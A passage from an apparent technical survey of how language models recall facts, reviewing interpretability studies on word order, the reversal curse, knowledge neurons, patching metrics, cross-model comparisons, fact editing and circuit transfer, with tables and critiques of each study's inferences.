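They suspect that the model's attention favours certain positions, as Geva and colleagues proposed. The derivation above suggests another possibility, that when the relation comes first, the subject's vector can already contain information about the relation, so the final position could receive both at once. The subject is also closer to the final position in these templates, so the experiment can't separate the effects of distance and order.

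The subject can take effect before the relation, even in the same models. For word forms such as past tenses, Wang and colleagues found a strong subject effect from the first layer, while the relation effect rose gradually.

### Languages that put the verb last

English is convenient for testing recall in left-to-right models because the object can easily come at the end of a sentence. In Turkish, Japanese, Korean and Persian, the verb usually comes last, so a sentence about Mozart's birth has the order "Mozart in Salzburg was born". A left-to-right model would have to produce "Salzburg" before reading the verb that expresses the relation. Researchers therefore need templates that move the object to the end, which can be hard to write and can sound unnatural.

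*How Do Multilingual Models Remember?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) compares two multilingual models on templates in many languages. XGLM, with 7.5 billion parameters, reads from left to right, so it could be tested only on templates that end with the object. mT5, with 3.7 billion parameters, could be tested on every template, because its encoder reads the whole sentence, including any words after the gap where the object belongs, before its decoder writes the answer. The table shows how many facts each model got right in six of the languages.

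| Language | Usual position of the verb | XGLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Middle | 1,812 | 1,543 |
| Spanish | Middle | 1,380 | 1,192 |
| Turkish | End | 418 | 1,058 |
| Korean | End | 116 | 630 |
| Persian | End | 7 | 406 |
| Japanese | End | 6 | 358 |

The number of usable templates and the amount of training text also vary between languages, so these counts don't measure the effect of word order on accuracy. XGLM's training data, for example, contains no Persian. Fierro and colleagues left Japanese and Persian out of their main analysis of XGLM, so the evidence on verb-last languages in a left-to-right model comes only from Turkish and Korean.

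Two parts of the standard account held in XGLM across the languages analysed. The last subject token was important in the early layers, and information from the subject reached the final position late, at around layer 25. But XGLM lacked the peak in the early and middle MLP layers that Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2. The peak was missing in English too, so its absence reflects a difference between the models, not the languages. Attribute extraction relied on MLP layers as well as attention, although attention did more of it in English.

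XGLM depended heavily on the words outside the subject. Blocking them in the early and middle layers lowered the probability of the answer by about 80%, compared with about 40% in GPT-2 XL and 20% in GPT-J. Fierro and colleagues counted every token outside the subject as part of the relation, so reliance on the first token may have inflated these figures. *Paths Not Taken* avoids part of this problem by marking the relation's words by hand, and finds similar patterns in English and other languages.

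In Korean and Arabic, XGLM kept depending on the words outside the subject until the last layers. In Turkish, which puts the verb last as Korean does, it followed the more common pattern, so verb position doesn't explain the exceptions. The Korean result is based on only 116 facts.

Enrichment could depend on the relation in mT5 whatever the word order, because the encoder attends in both directions. The MLP layers mattered at both the first and the last token of the subject, throughout the encoder. Every token of the subject can attend to the whole name in mT5's encoder, whereas only the last one can in a left-to-right model.

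Fierro and colleagues also copied the vector at the final position of English prompts into prompts in other languages. For example, the English prompt might be "Greece's capital is" and the Spanish one "El idioma oficial de Grecia es" ("The official language of Greece is"). When they patched layers 15 to 21 of XGLM, the model often answered the English question in the other language, which here would be "Atenas". In these layers, the vector specified the relation but not the language of the answer.

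In this pair of prompts, the English one starts with the subject and the Spanish one with the relation. If the result holds for such pairs, a relation vector formed in one order works in the other, and the vector at "Grecia" could still lead to the capital after the prompt had asked for a language. But Fierro and colleagues didn't control for word order, so the pairs of prompts also differ in other ways. In mT5, information about the relation and the language reached the final position at about the same layers, so Fierro and colleagues couldn't separate the two.

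### When the question asks for the subject

In "The capital of France is", the relation comes before the subject, but the answer is still the object. In a reversed question, such as "Paris is the capital of", the object is given and the answer is the subject. There is evidence that this reversal affects whether a model answers correctly.

The best-known finding is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to answer "What is B?", as Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues summarise it in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). Later researchers attributed this failure to left-to-right training, to how models learn over the course of training, or to text that mostly states facts in one direction.

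The standard account of recall makes the failure unsurprising. Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and a model that has learned to add "Boardwalk" to the vector at "Oasis" can answer a question about where the band first played. A question about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk starts from the other name. Answering it requires a separate association that adds "Oasis" to the vector at "Boardwalk", which the same weights don't automatically produce.

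Calderon and colleagues, mostly at Google Research, asked whether models that fail on such questions lack the fact or can't retrieve it. They built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In each fact, the subject is whichever of the two entities comes first in the source text. A direct question asks for the object and a reverse question asks for the subject. Every fact has ten questions:

- Two test encoding. The model receives the source text up to the object and either completes the sentence or answers a direct question about it.
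- Four test recall without that context, as two direct and two reverse questions.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

Calderon and colleagues had 13 models answer each question eight times, with and without thinking (writing out intermediate steps before the answer). Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the 13, graded the roughly 4.5 million responses. A model passed a question if more than half of its graded answers were right. They counted a fact as encoded if the model passed at least one encoding question without thinking, and as known if it passed all four recall questions.

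Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. Part of the difference between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would encode 99% of facts but know only 66%. Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but the two percentages still aren't directly comparable.

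The comparison between directions avoids this problem because each direction has two recall questions. Among the facts GPT-5 had encoded, its recall rate without thinking was 82.9% for direct questions and 74% for reverse ones. All of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions. Wording mattered less than direction. In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant differences between questions that stay close to the source text and more natural ones.

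The gap between directions still has more than one possible cause. Reversing a question changes its answer, and an obscure subject's name may be harder to produce than a familiar place. Other documents may also state the same fact in the opposite order, which would make the gap smaller than for facts a model had seen in only one direction.

On multiple-choice questions, nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but can't always retrieve it. In a blog post of the same name, Calderon and Yona (2026) call the reversal curse "a recall problem".

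The multiple-choice result doesn't establish this. A reverse question with options might ask who played their first gig at the Boardwalk and list Oasis among four bands. Once "Oasis" is in the prompt, the model could pick the right band using the association it learned from Oasis to the Boardwalk, without having one from the Boardwalk to Oasis. The result does show that the model has stored the fact in some form, but the encoding test had already shown that.

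Thinking also cut GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2, raising recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues found that answers became more consistent in the models trained to think before answering, which suggests that the gain didn't come simply from more varied answers giving the model more chances to be right. They argue that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has encoded. The model could be writing down candidate bands and checking each against the Boardwalk, which would turn a reverse question into several direct ones, but their experiment doesn't test this.

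## Does rewording the query change which parts of the model answer it?

A model may use different components to answer "The capital of France is" and "France's capital is", even though both ask for the same fact. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested an early theory that a model stores each fact in a few knowledge neurons, which predicts that every wording of a query should depend on the same neurons. The prediction failed for most facts in the largest model they studied.

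### The consistency score

To find the knowledge neurons for a prompt, researchers usually use integrated gradients. They move one neuron's activation in small steps from a baseline to its normal value and measure how strongly the probability of the right answer responds along the way:

attribution = (normal activation − baseline) × average slope of the answer's probability between the two

*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) describes counting a neuron as a knowledge neuron for a prompt if its attribution exceeds a chosen threshold. Rewording the prompt requires a new calculation, which can produce a different set of neurons.

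Chen and colleagues compare the sets with a consistency score:

consistency = neurons found for more than one wording / neurons found for any wording

Suppose three wordings of a fact give the neuron sets {a, b, c}, {b, d} and {e, f}. Only one of the six different neurons, b, appears more than once, so the score is 1/6, or about 0.17. A stricter score that counted only neurons found for every wording would be 0. Chen and colleagues chose the looser version to allow for errors in finding the neurons.

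They took paraphrases from ParaRel and applied three localization methods to each of three models. They classed a fact as inconsistent if its score fell below a low threshold. All three methods agreed that a fact was inconsistent for 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3 8B, the inconsistent facts had an average score of 0.03, and even the consistent ones averaged only 0.16 to 0.19, about the same as the invented example.

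Chen and colleagues propose an alternative called Query Localization, in which knowledge neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and attention selects which ones to activate. As evidence for the role of attention, they weakened the strongest attention scores for a query. This made the query's own knowledge neurons less active but had little effect on the neurons for its other wordings.

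### Erasing the neurons

If the theory of knowledge neurons were right, erasing the neurons found with one wording of a query should also remove the answer when the query is reworded. Chen and colleagues set the weights of these neurons to zero and scored the result from 0 to 1 on three tests: whether the erasure removed the answer to the original query, whether it did the same for paraphrases, and whether it left the answers to unrelated queries unchanged. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

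| Facts | Neurons erased | Original query | Paraphrases | Unrelated queries | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Found for one query | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | Found for one query | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | Found for any wording | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | Found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, whose neurons hardly overlap between wordings, erasing one query's neurons almost never affected the answers to its paraphrases. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings did affect them, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity and damaged its answers to unrelated queries. Part of that damage follows from the definition of an inconsistent fact, because erasing sets that hardly overlap removes many neurons. The perplexity figures come from only five randomly chosen passages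 at a time.

### How much of the inconsistency is noise?

A low score could also come from a poor localization method. Suppose a fact depends on the same 20 neurons in every wording, and the method returns 20 neurons for each of two wordings. If half the neurons it returns are right and the rest are random errors, the two lists will share about five neurons and contain 35 different ones, for a score of 0.14. If only a quarter are right, the score drops to 0.03. These figures are close to the averages for the two groups of facts in Llama 3 8B, although in this example the neurons behind the fact don't change with the wording. With more than two wordings, the scores would be somewhat higher, because a shared neuron would have more chances to appear twice.

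Some of the evidence that Chen and colleagues offer against this explanation is weak. They report a highly significant difference in consistency between the two groups, but they had used consistency to form the groups. They also point to the agreement between their three methods. In Llama 3 8B, the methods individually classed 84%, 85% and 82% of facts as inconsistent, and all three agreed on 77%, whereas independent methods would agree on about 59%. But all three are versions of integrated gradients and could make the same mistakes.

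The erasure results are harder to explain as noise. Erasing a query's neurons affected the query itself about as much for inconsistent facts as for consistent ones, but for inconsistent facts it rarely affected the paraphrases. Randomly chosen neurons would have had little effect on either the query or its paraphrases. So at least some of the neurons matter for one wording and not for others.

A further experiment suggests that the share of inconsistent facts is still too high. Chen and colleagues tried choosing neurons by their attributions across all the wordings at once:

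neuron's score = *β*₁ × average attribution − *β*₂ × spread of its attributions across wordings

The researchers choose the two weights *β*₁ and *β*₂. For inconsistent facts, the effect of erasing the highest-scoring neurons carried over to paraphrases at 0.30 instead of 0.04, and perplexity rose by only 9%. These facts therefore do have neurons that matter for several wordings, which a search based on one query at a time tends to miss. Averaging over wordings would reduce random error, so we would also expect this result if part of the inconsistency is noise.

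The opposite mistake is also possible, because neurons can be consistent across rewordings without storing the fact. *Darkness Visible* found that eight neurons kept appearing among the 20 top-scoring neurons for prompts with different answers. From those counts, any two of the prompts share at least five of their 20 neurons on average, which would give a consistency score of at least 0.14 for two unrelated facts. The comparison with Llama 3 is rough because the models and selection rules differ, but a baseline measured on queries about different facts would make the paraphrase scores much easier to interpret.

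*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) shows the same problem with a group of 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Setting the 12 neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had no effect. The group also passed a paraphrase test, in which switching off every possible combination of the 12 had closely matching effects on the original and reworded questions (a rank correlation of 0.96 to 1.00).

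Yet replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals left the answer almost unchanged. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so they supplied a constant signal that the model needed but that showed no sign of carrying information about Paris in particular. The experiment covered only ten questions and one very small model, but it shows that passing a paraphrase test isn't enough to link a neuron to a fact.

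Yona and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to an entity across questions about its different attributes, and tested whether the same neurons respond to aliases, acronyms, misspellings and names in other languages. They found neurons that act as an access point to an entity, though not for every entity. Some of what stays the same across wordings may therefore be how the model recognizes the subject, which in the standard account happens before the relation has any effect.

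### Completing a sentence and answering a question

Turning a statement into a question can alter its length, word order and final words, so it's a bigger change than most paraphrases. The clearest evidence comes from training experiments, in which researchers control how a fact first appears in the training data.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, covering birth date, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on these texts and then finetuned them on questions about half of the people. The models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half. When each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences in random order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

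To learn what had changed inside the models, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear classifiers to predict each attribute from the vectors at several positions in the biography. In models trained on one biography per person, a classifier couldn't identify the employer until just before the text named it. In models trained on varied biographies, it could identify all six attributes almost perfectly before the text stated any of them. Subject enrichment therefore seems to depend on varied training text. A model that has seen a fact in only one context may complete the sentence using all the preceding text rather than just the name.

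The question format itself may not be the main obstacle. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, a conference paper without peer review, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with Llama 3.2 3B and 10,000 invented people. The model correctly answered 35.9% of questions about new people when it was trained on biographies first and questions afterwards, and 74.7% when the two were mixed. After the two-stage training, it correctly answered 78.9% of questions about the birth date, which came first in every biography, but only 16.4% about the employer, which came fifth.

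Zhang and colleagues then applied a classifier trained on one format to vectors from the other. After two-stage training, vectors from whole biographies and from questions matched poorly. Most of the mismatch disappeared when they cut the biography down to the sentence that stated the fact. They conclude that the mismatch comes from the length of the text before the fact, or from the fact's position in the biography. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that the birth date, the only attribute that directly followed the name, scored 33% even without varied wording.

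In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found that models can learn to answer questions about facts they memorised by rote. They had models memorise pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", then briefly finetuned them on half of the pairs using real questions such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 0.36 to 0.76, including on pairs left out of the finetuning. In one test on who wrote which book, finetuning on a single pair with a single question was enough to reach about 0.75 on new wordings. The method improved eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The pairs may transfer more easily than Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies because no sentences separate the subject from the object. Wu and colleagues also started from pretrained models that could already handle questions,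 whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models had seen only biographies.

### Where the wording takes effect

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the fact from the format by training two copies of a model in two stages. In the first stage, one copy saw facts only as statements, while the other saw the same facts in five formats, including questions. In the second stage, both copies learned new facts from identical statements, such as "The capital of X is Y." The table shows how often each copy of Pythia-410M then gave the right capital for these new facts.

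| Wording of the query | Trained on statements only | Trained on five formats |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Neither copy was trained on the last three wordings. The copy trained on statements had learned the new facts but failed to produce them when a colon replaced "is" in the query. In a five-relation version of the experiment, changing the end of the list query to "is" raised accuracy from almost zero to about 81%. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the query made no difference.

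To find where the wording takes effect, Jang and colleagues used activation patching. They replaced the vector at the final position of the failing list query with the one from the statement, and accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap reduced accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Swapping the vector at the country's name had no effect.

The replacement vector didn't need to come from the same fact. A vector from a query about a different country restored 95.1% of answers, and one from a query about a currency restored 94.6%. Adding a single direction, calculated from prompts that didn't mention capitals, reached 92.1%. In these models, the final position seems to need a general signal to extract an answer, and some wordings fail to produce it.

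This gives another explanation for Query Localization. Two wordings could depend on different neurons because the neurons prepare the final position to extract the answer, while the fact stays in the same place. Chen and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish the two explanations, since erasing either kind of neuron would make one wording fail. Jang and colleagues' result is clearer, but it concerns facts that small models had just learned in a single form. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for instance, got 60% of the list queries right without intervention, probably because its pretraining text contained more such lists. Wording may make less difference for facts that a model has seen in many forms. When Hernandez and colleagues reworded prompts for four relations, for example, their linear maps worked about as well as before.

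### Naming the subject in an earlier sentence

Outside experiments, people often mention a subject first and ask about it later. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested whether this makes facts harder to recall. Their prompt describes a person who is travelling to a country on business and has to fill in government forms, then asks which language that person should use, instead of asking for the country's official language. The person's name is invented and doesn't occur in the large text collections they searched, so it can't suggest the answer.

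One study tested nine models on 1,742 facts from nine relations in English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Accuracy was generally lower than for direct questions in every language. It fell most on questions about native languages, capitals and headquarters, and hardly changed on questions about continents, possibly because there are so few continents to choose from. On questions about manufacturers, it improved in English and Chinese. In the Llama and Gemma families, the gap was smaller in larger models.

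The study measures only behaviour, and its prompts differ from direct questions in more than the indirect reference. The question about government forms also words the relation differently and adds an unrelated scene. We therefore can't tell whether the models had trouble connecting the person with the country or recognising which fact the question was about. The country's name still appears in the prompt, so the usual enrichment could happen there. The extra difficulty would then arise later, when the final position has to find the right subject. Patching the vector at the country's name would test this.

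Replacing the invented names with common real ones raised accuracy for some model-language pairs and lowered it for others. In English prompts, using names from the five languages changed accuracy by only about one point for most models. The person's name seems to matter much less here than how the prompt refers to the country.

### Adding a date to the query

Replacing one year in a query with another is a more controlled change than rewriting the sentence, because every other word stays the same. Niwa and colleagues made this change and found that the year influences the answer both through the subject's vector (the subject-mediated route) and through the final position (the direct route).

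The direct route matters only from the middle layers onwards, later than the route through the subject. The probability of the right answer fell only slightly when the words of the relation, such as "played" in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", were blocked from attending to the year.

In a separate test, Niwa and colleagues blocked all attention to the year except along the two routes. This preserved 69% to 90% of the year's normal effect on the answer, depending on the model, so the rest must travel through other positions. Both routes helped on 73% to 82% of the queries where at least one did.

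Two further interventions confirmed that questions about politicians' positions depend more on the subject's vector, and questions about athletes' teams more on the direct route. Copying the subject's vector from one year's prompt to another's moved the score of the first year's answer by 59% to 77% of the full difference for positions, but only 29% to 50% for teams. Adding the signal that the final position reads from the year had the larger effect for teams. Across the four models, the same queries tended to rely more on the same route, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.82 between pairs of models, which suggests that the balance depends more on the query than on accidents of training.

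Moving the year after the name, as in "Cristiano Ronaldo, in 2010, played for", would have to change the mechanism, because the subject-mediated route would disappear in its present form. Niwa and colleagues didn't test this, since in English that order makes the sentence unusual or changes its construction, and either might account for any difference. Their results cover one prompt format in English and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

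### Phrasing and the choice between memory and context

Wording can also affect whether a model uses a stored fact at all. Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model can answer from memory ("Warsaw") or from the context ("London"). Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, put such conflicts to 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They tried five ways of asking for the capital after the false statement:

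- a question followed by "A:"
- the plain completion "The capital of Poland is"
- the possessive "Poland's capital is"
- the completion preceded by "I learned that"
- the completion preceded by "Of course,"

The paper used 2,000 prompts per combination to test whether each model gave a higher probability to the true capital or the false one. Qwen3-14B preferred the true capital in 0% of cases after the question, 71% after the plain completion and 95% after "Of course,", so phrasing alone moved the result by 95 percentage points. The abstract gives a maximum of 80, but the detailed results contain several larger swings, including Qwen3-32B's from 2.1% to 95.2%. In the Pythia family, the largest difference between two phrasings grew from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest, while in GPT-2 models it was 7 to 16.

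The direction of the effect varies between models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) also compares completions with questions when the prompt contains a false statement. Asking a question instead of using a completion made the false and true answers almost equal in GPT-2, put the true answer ahead in Pythia, and changed Llama least. The paper's explanation is that a completion which repeats the false statement's wording makes the model more likely to copy the whole sentence. In Qwen3-14B, however, the question favoured the false answer and the completion that repeated the statement favoured the true one, so copying can't explain both results. A conclusion about whether a model favours stored facts over the prompt may therefore apply only to one phrasing.

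Text between the false statement and the question can affect the answer as much as the question itself. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells there. The share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, but fell by 39 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral.

These are all measurements of behaviour. Fouilhé and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the final position and found that the scores of the two capitals separate clearly only in the second half of the network. But they compared prompts with and without the extra text, and with "is" and "is not" in the false statement, not the five phrasings, so we don't know which components respond to "Of course,". The phrase might strengthen recall of the true capital, or it might weaken copying without changing recall. Applying Chughtai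 and colleagues' direct logit attribution to the same conflict under two phrasings could distinguish these possibilities, because it would show whether the contribution changed for the heads that read from "Poland" or the heads that read from "London".

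## How far do claims about where facts are stored reach beyond the prompts tested?

Researchers often conclude from patching experiments that certain layers "store facts". This can mean three different things:

1. The component matters for the model's answers to the tested prompts.
2. The component stores the facts.
3. The component will also matter for prompts that nobody has tested.

To support the first claim, researchers need to change the component's output on the tested prompts and show that this changes the answers more than the same change to a random component of the same kind does.

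The second claim needs more evidence, because a component can matter without storing anything. It might assemble the subject's name, carry the fact from one position to another or supply a signal that every answer needs. Qwen3-0.6B has 12 neurons of the last kind, which mattered for questions about capitals but had nearly the same values whichever capital the question asked for. To show that a component stores a fact, researchers have to show that the fact is in its output and was not already in its input.

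Testing the third claim requires new prompts, which should differ from the old ones in relation, subject or wording. Researchers should choose the component before they see the new results.

No claim in the list implies the next one. A component can also store a fact and still not matter for a prompt, because the model can reach the answer another way.

### The settings of a patching experiment

Even the first claim depends on how researchers measure the effect. Causal tracing usually measures the probability of the right answer, but researchers can instead use the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a particular wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, and measured the effects both ways. For each measure, they divided the summed effects at the last subject token by those at the middle tokens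 of the subject's name.

| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped it for another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token looks over four times as important as the middle tokens when the prompt is corrupted by swapping the subject and the effect is measured by probability, but less important than they do when the prompt is corrupted with noise and the effect is measured by logit difference. The model and the facts are the same in all four combinations of corruption method and metric.

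Probability exaggerates the difference between the effects of restoring the two tokens because it doesn't rise in proportion to the scores. Suppose that "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers and that "Paris" scores 4 points lower in the corrupted run, which gives it a probability of about 0.02. Restoring a middle token adds 2 points to its score and raises its probability to 0.12, while restoring the last token adds 4 points and raises it to 0.50. The last token's effect is twice as large in points but almost five times as large in probability.

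Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already reduced the answer's probability to 0.03, no component can lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend using logit difference and, where possible, swapping the subject instead of adding noise. They also recommend patching single layers first, because restoring several together gave a sharper peak, which in one comparison was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. GPT-2 XL answered only 49% of their prompts correctly, so these ratios come from a mixture of facts it knew and facts it didn't.

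### Seventeen models

The standard account came from GPT-style models, and Choe and colleagues tested how much of it holds elsewhere. They used 17 models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models were smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model, a process called distillation. For each model, Choe and colleagues took 100 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly and ran three tests at the last subject token:

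- **Restoration** is causal tracing, applied to one layer's attention or MLP output at a time.
- **Severing** repeats Meng and colleagues' freezing experiment, keeping one layer's attention or MLP output at its corrupted value while restoring the whole vector.
- **Knockout** sets the attention or MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero and measures how far the attributes rate falls, also counting tokens that are only similar in meaning to words in the Wikipedia paragraphs.

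In most GPT and Llama models, restoring the early MLP layers had the largest effect. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models distilled into Qwen, restoring early attention also had a large effect, but severing attention did almost nothing. The table shows how much of the recovery disappeared when Choe and colleagues severed the layer where each component's effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
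|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By the severing test, all four models depend mainly on MLP layers. Choe and colleagues used knockout to decide between this result and the one that conflicts with it. Zeroing the early MLP layers sharply lowered the attributes rate in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In the two Qwen-based models, zeroing the early attention layers had this effect. The researchers concluded that Qwen-based models hold many of their facts in early attention layers, and argued that severing fails to show this because information can take other paths around a blocked attention layer.

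The division between families has exceptions. Early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large, and knockout pointed to early attention in Llama 3.2 3B. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek gave inconsistent results, and in the 14-billion-parameter version both early attention and early MLP layers contributed. Choe and colleagues found that a model's MLP size, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary size did not consistently predict which component dominated.

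### Storage or name assembly?

Early attention in Qwen could be assembling the subject's name rather than storing facts about it. Choe and colleagues didn't test this inference in this form, but it would explain why restoring early attention helps while severing it does little. Restoring it would give the later layers the subject's identity. Severing it would matter little because the restored vector already identifies the subject, so the MLP layers can still recall the fact. Meng and colleagues explained a similar pair of results in GPT-J in the same way.

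Knocking out attention can't rule out that attention stores words such as "Seattle". If attention never brings "Space" to the position of "Needle", the MLP layers there have no representation of the landmark to enrich, so those words will be missing whether or not attention stores them.

Name assembly doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because attention also has to gather the pieces of a name in Llama, yet most Llama models didn't show the pattern. One possible reason is that the effect of attention in Qwen was concentrated in a single early layer, and restoring one layer at a time shows a larger effect when the work happens in one layer than when it is spread over several.

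Early attention still mattered more in the Qwen-based models than in the GPT models when Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with single-token subjects, which is harder to explain because these subjects need no assembly. But a restored attention output comes from the clean run, so it can carry information about the subject's own token that the noise had corrupted. Later layers could then recognise the subject even if attention had added no facts about it. Choe and colleagues report only restoration for these subjects, so the effects of severing or knockout are unknown.

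A more decisive experiment would combine two subjects in one run, taking the early attention outputs at the last subject token from the Space Needle prompt and the MLP outputs there from a Colosseum prompt. If the vector at that token then contained "Seattle", attention would have supplied the fact, and if it contained only "Rome", the MLP layers would have.

### Can editing confirm where a fact is stored?

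If a layer stores a fact, it seems reasonable to expect that changing that layer is the best way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of several layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

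rewrite score = (probability after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

In GPT-J, facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to edit there, although they should be if tracing found where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, which ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor edit, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits inside that range also worked on those facts.

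Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. The choice of layer probably explains mostly the difference between the last layer and the others. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model could already recall. There the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

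The largest gains came from a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing result.

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where the vectors carry information about a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights can override it, so the best place for one may not be the best place for the other. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. They suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do, which they say would be surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

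A successful edit at the layer that causal tracing picked out is weak evidence that the layer stores the fact, because an edit at almost any other layer would have succeeded too. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and two models, the larger of which has 6 billion parameters.

### Moving a circuit to new prompts

The third claim is about prompts outside the original set. Researchers can test it with a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces a model's behaviour on some task. They run the model with everything outside the circuit fixed at values from a different prompt, then calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

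faithfulness = (circuit's result − result with everything fixed) / (full model's result − result with everything fixed)

To test whether a circuit transfers, researchers measure its faithfulness on prompts they didn't use to find it. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it adds nothing. The most systematic tests so far are on tasks other than factual recall.

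Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used four tasks: completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name; naming the object in a given box; adding numbers; and continuing a repeated sequence. They wrote 32 variants that kept each task the same but changed its syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on the other variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the loss of faithfulness was larger than sampling noise could explain.

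| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Object in a box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of 272 transfers, counting each direction separately, 172 (63%) succeeded. Nearly three quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so the success rate mostly reflects that task. In one box-task case, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

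Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can have high faithfulness on a set of prompts even if the model doesn't handle them all in the same way. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task had 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. Saynova and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about causal tracing, which still produced the usual peak when the model's answers came from a mixture of recall, heuristics and guesses.

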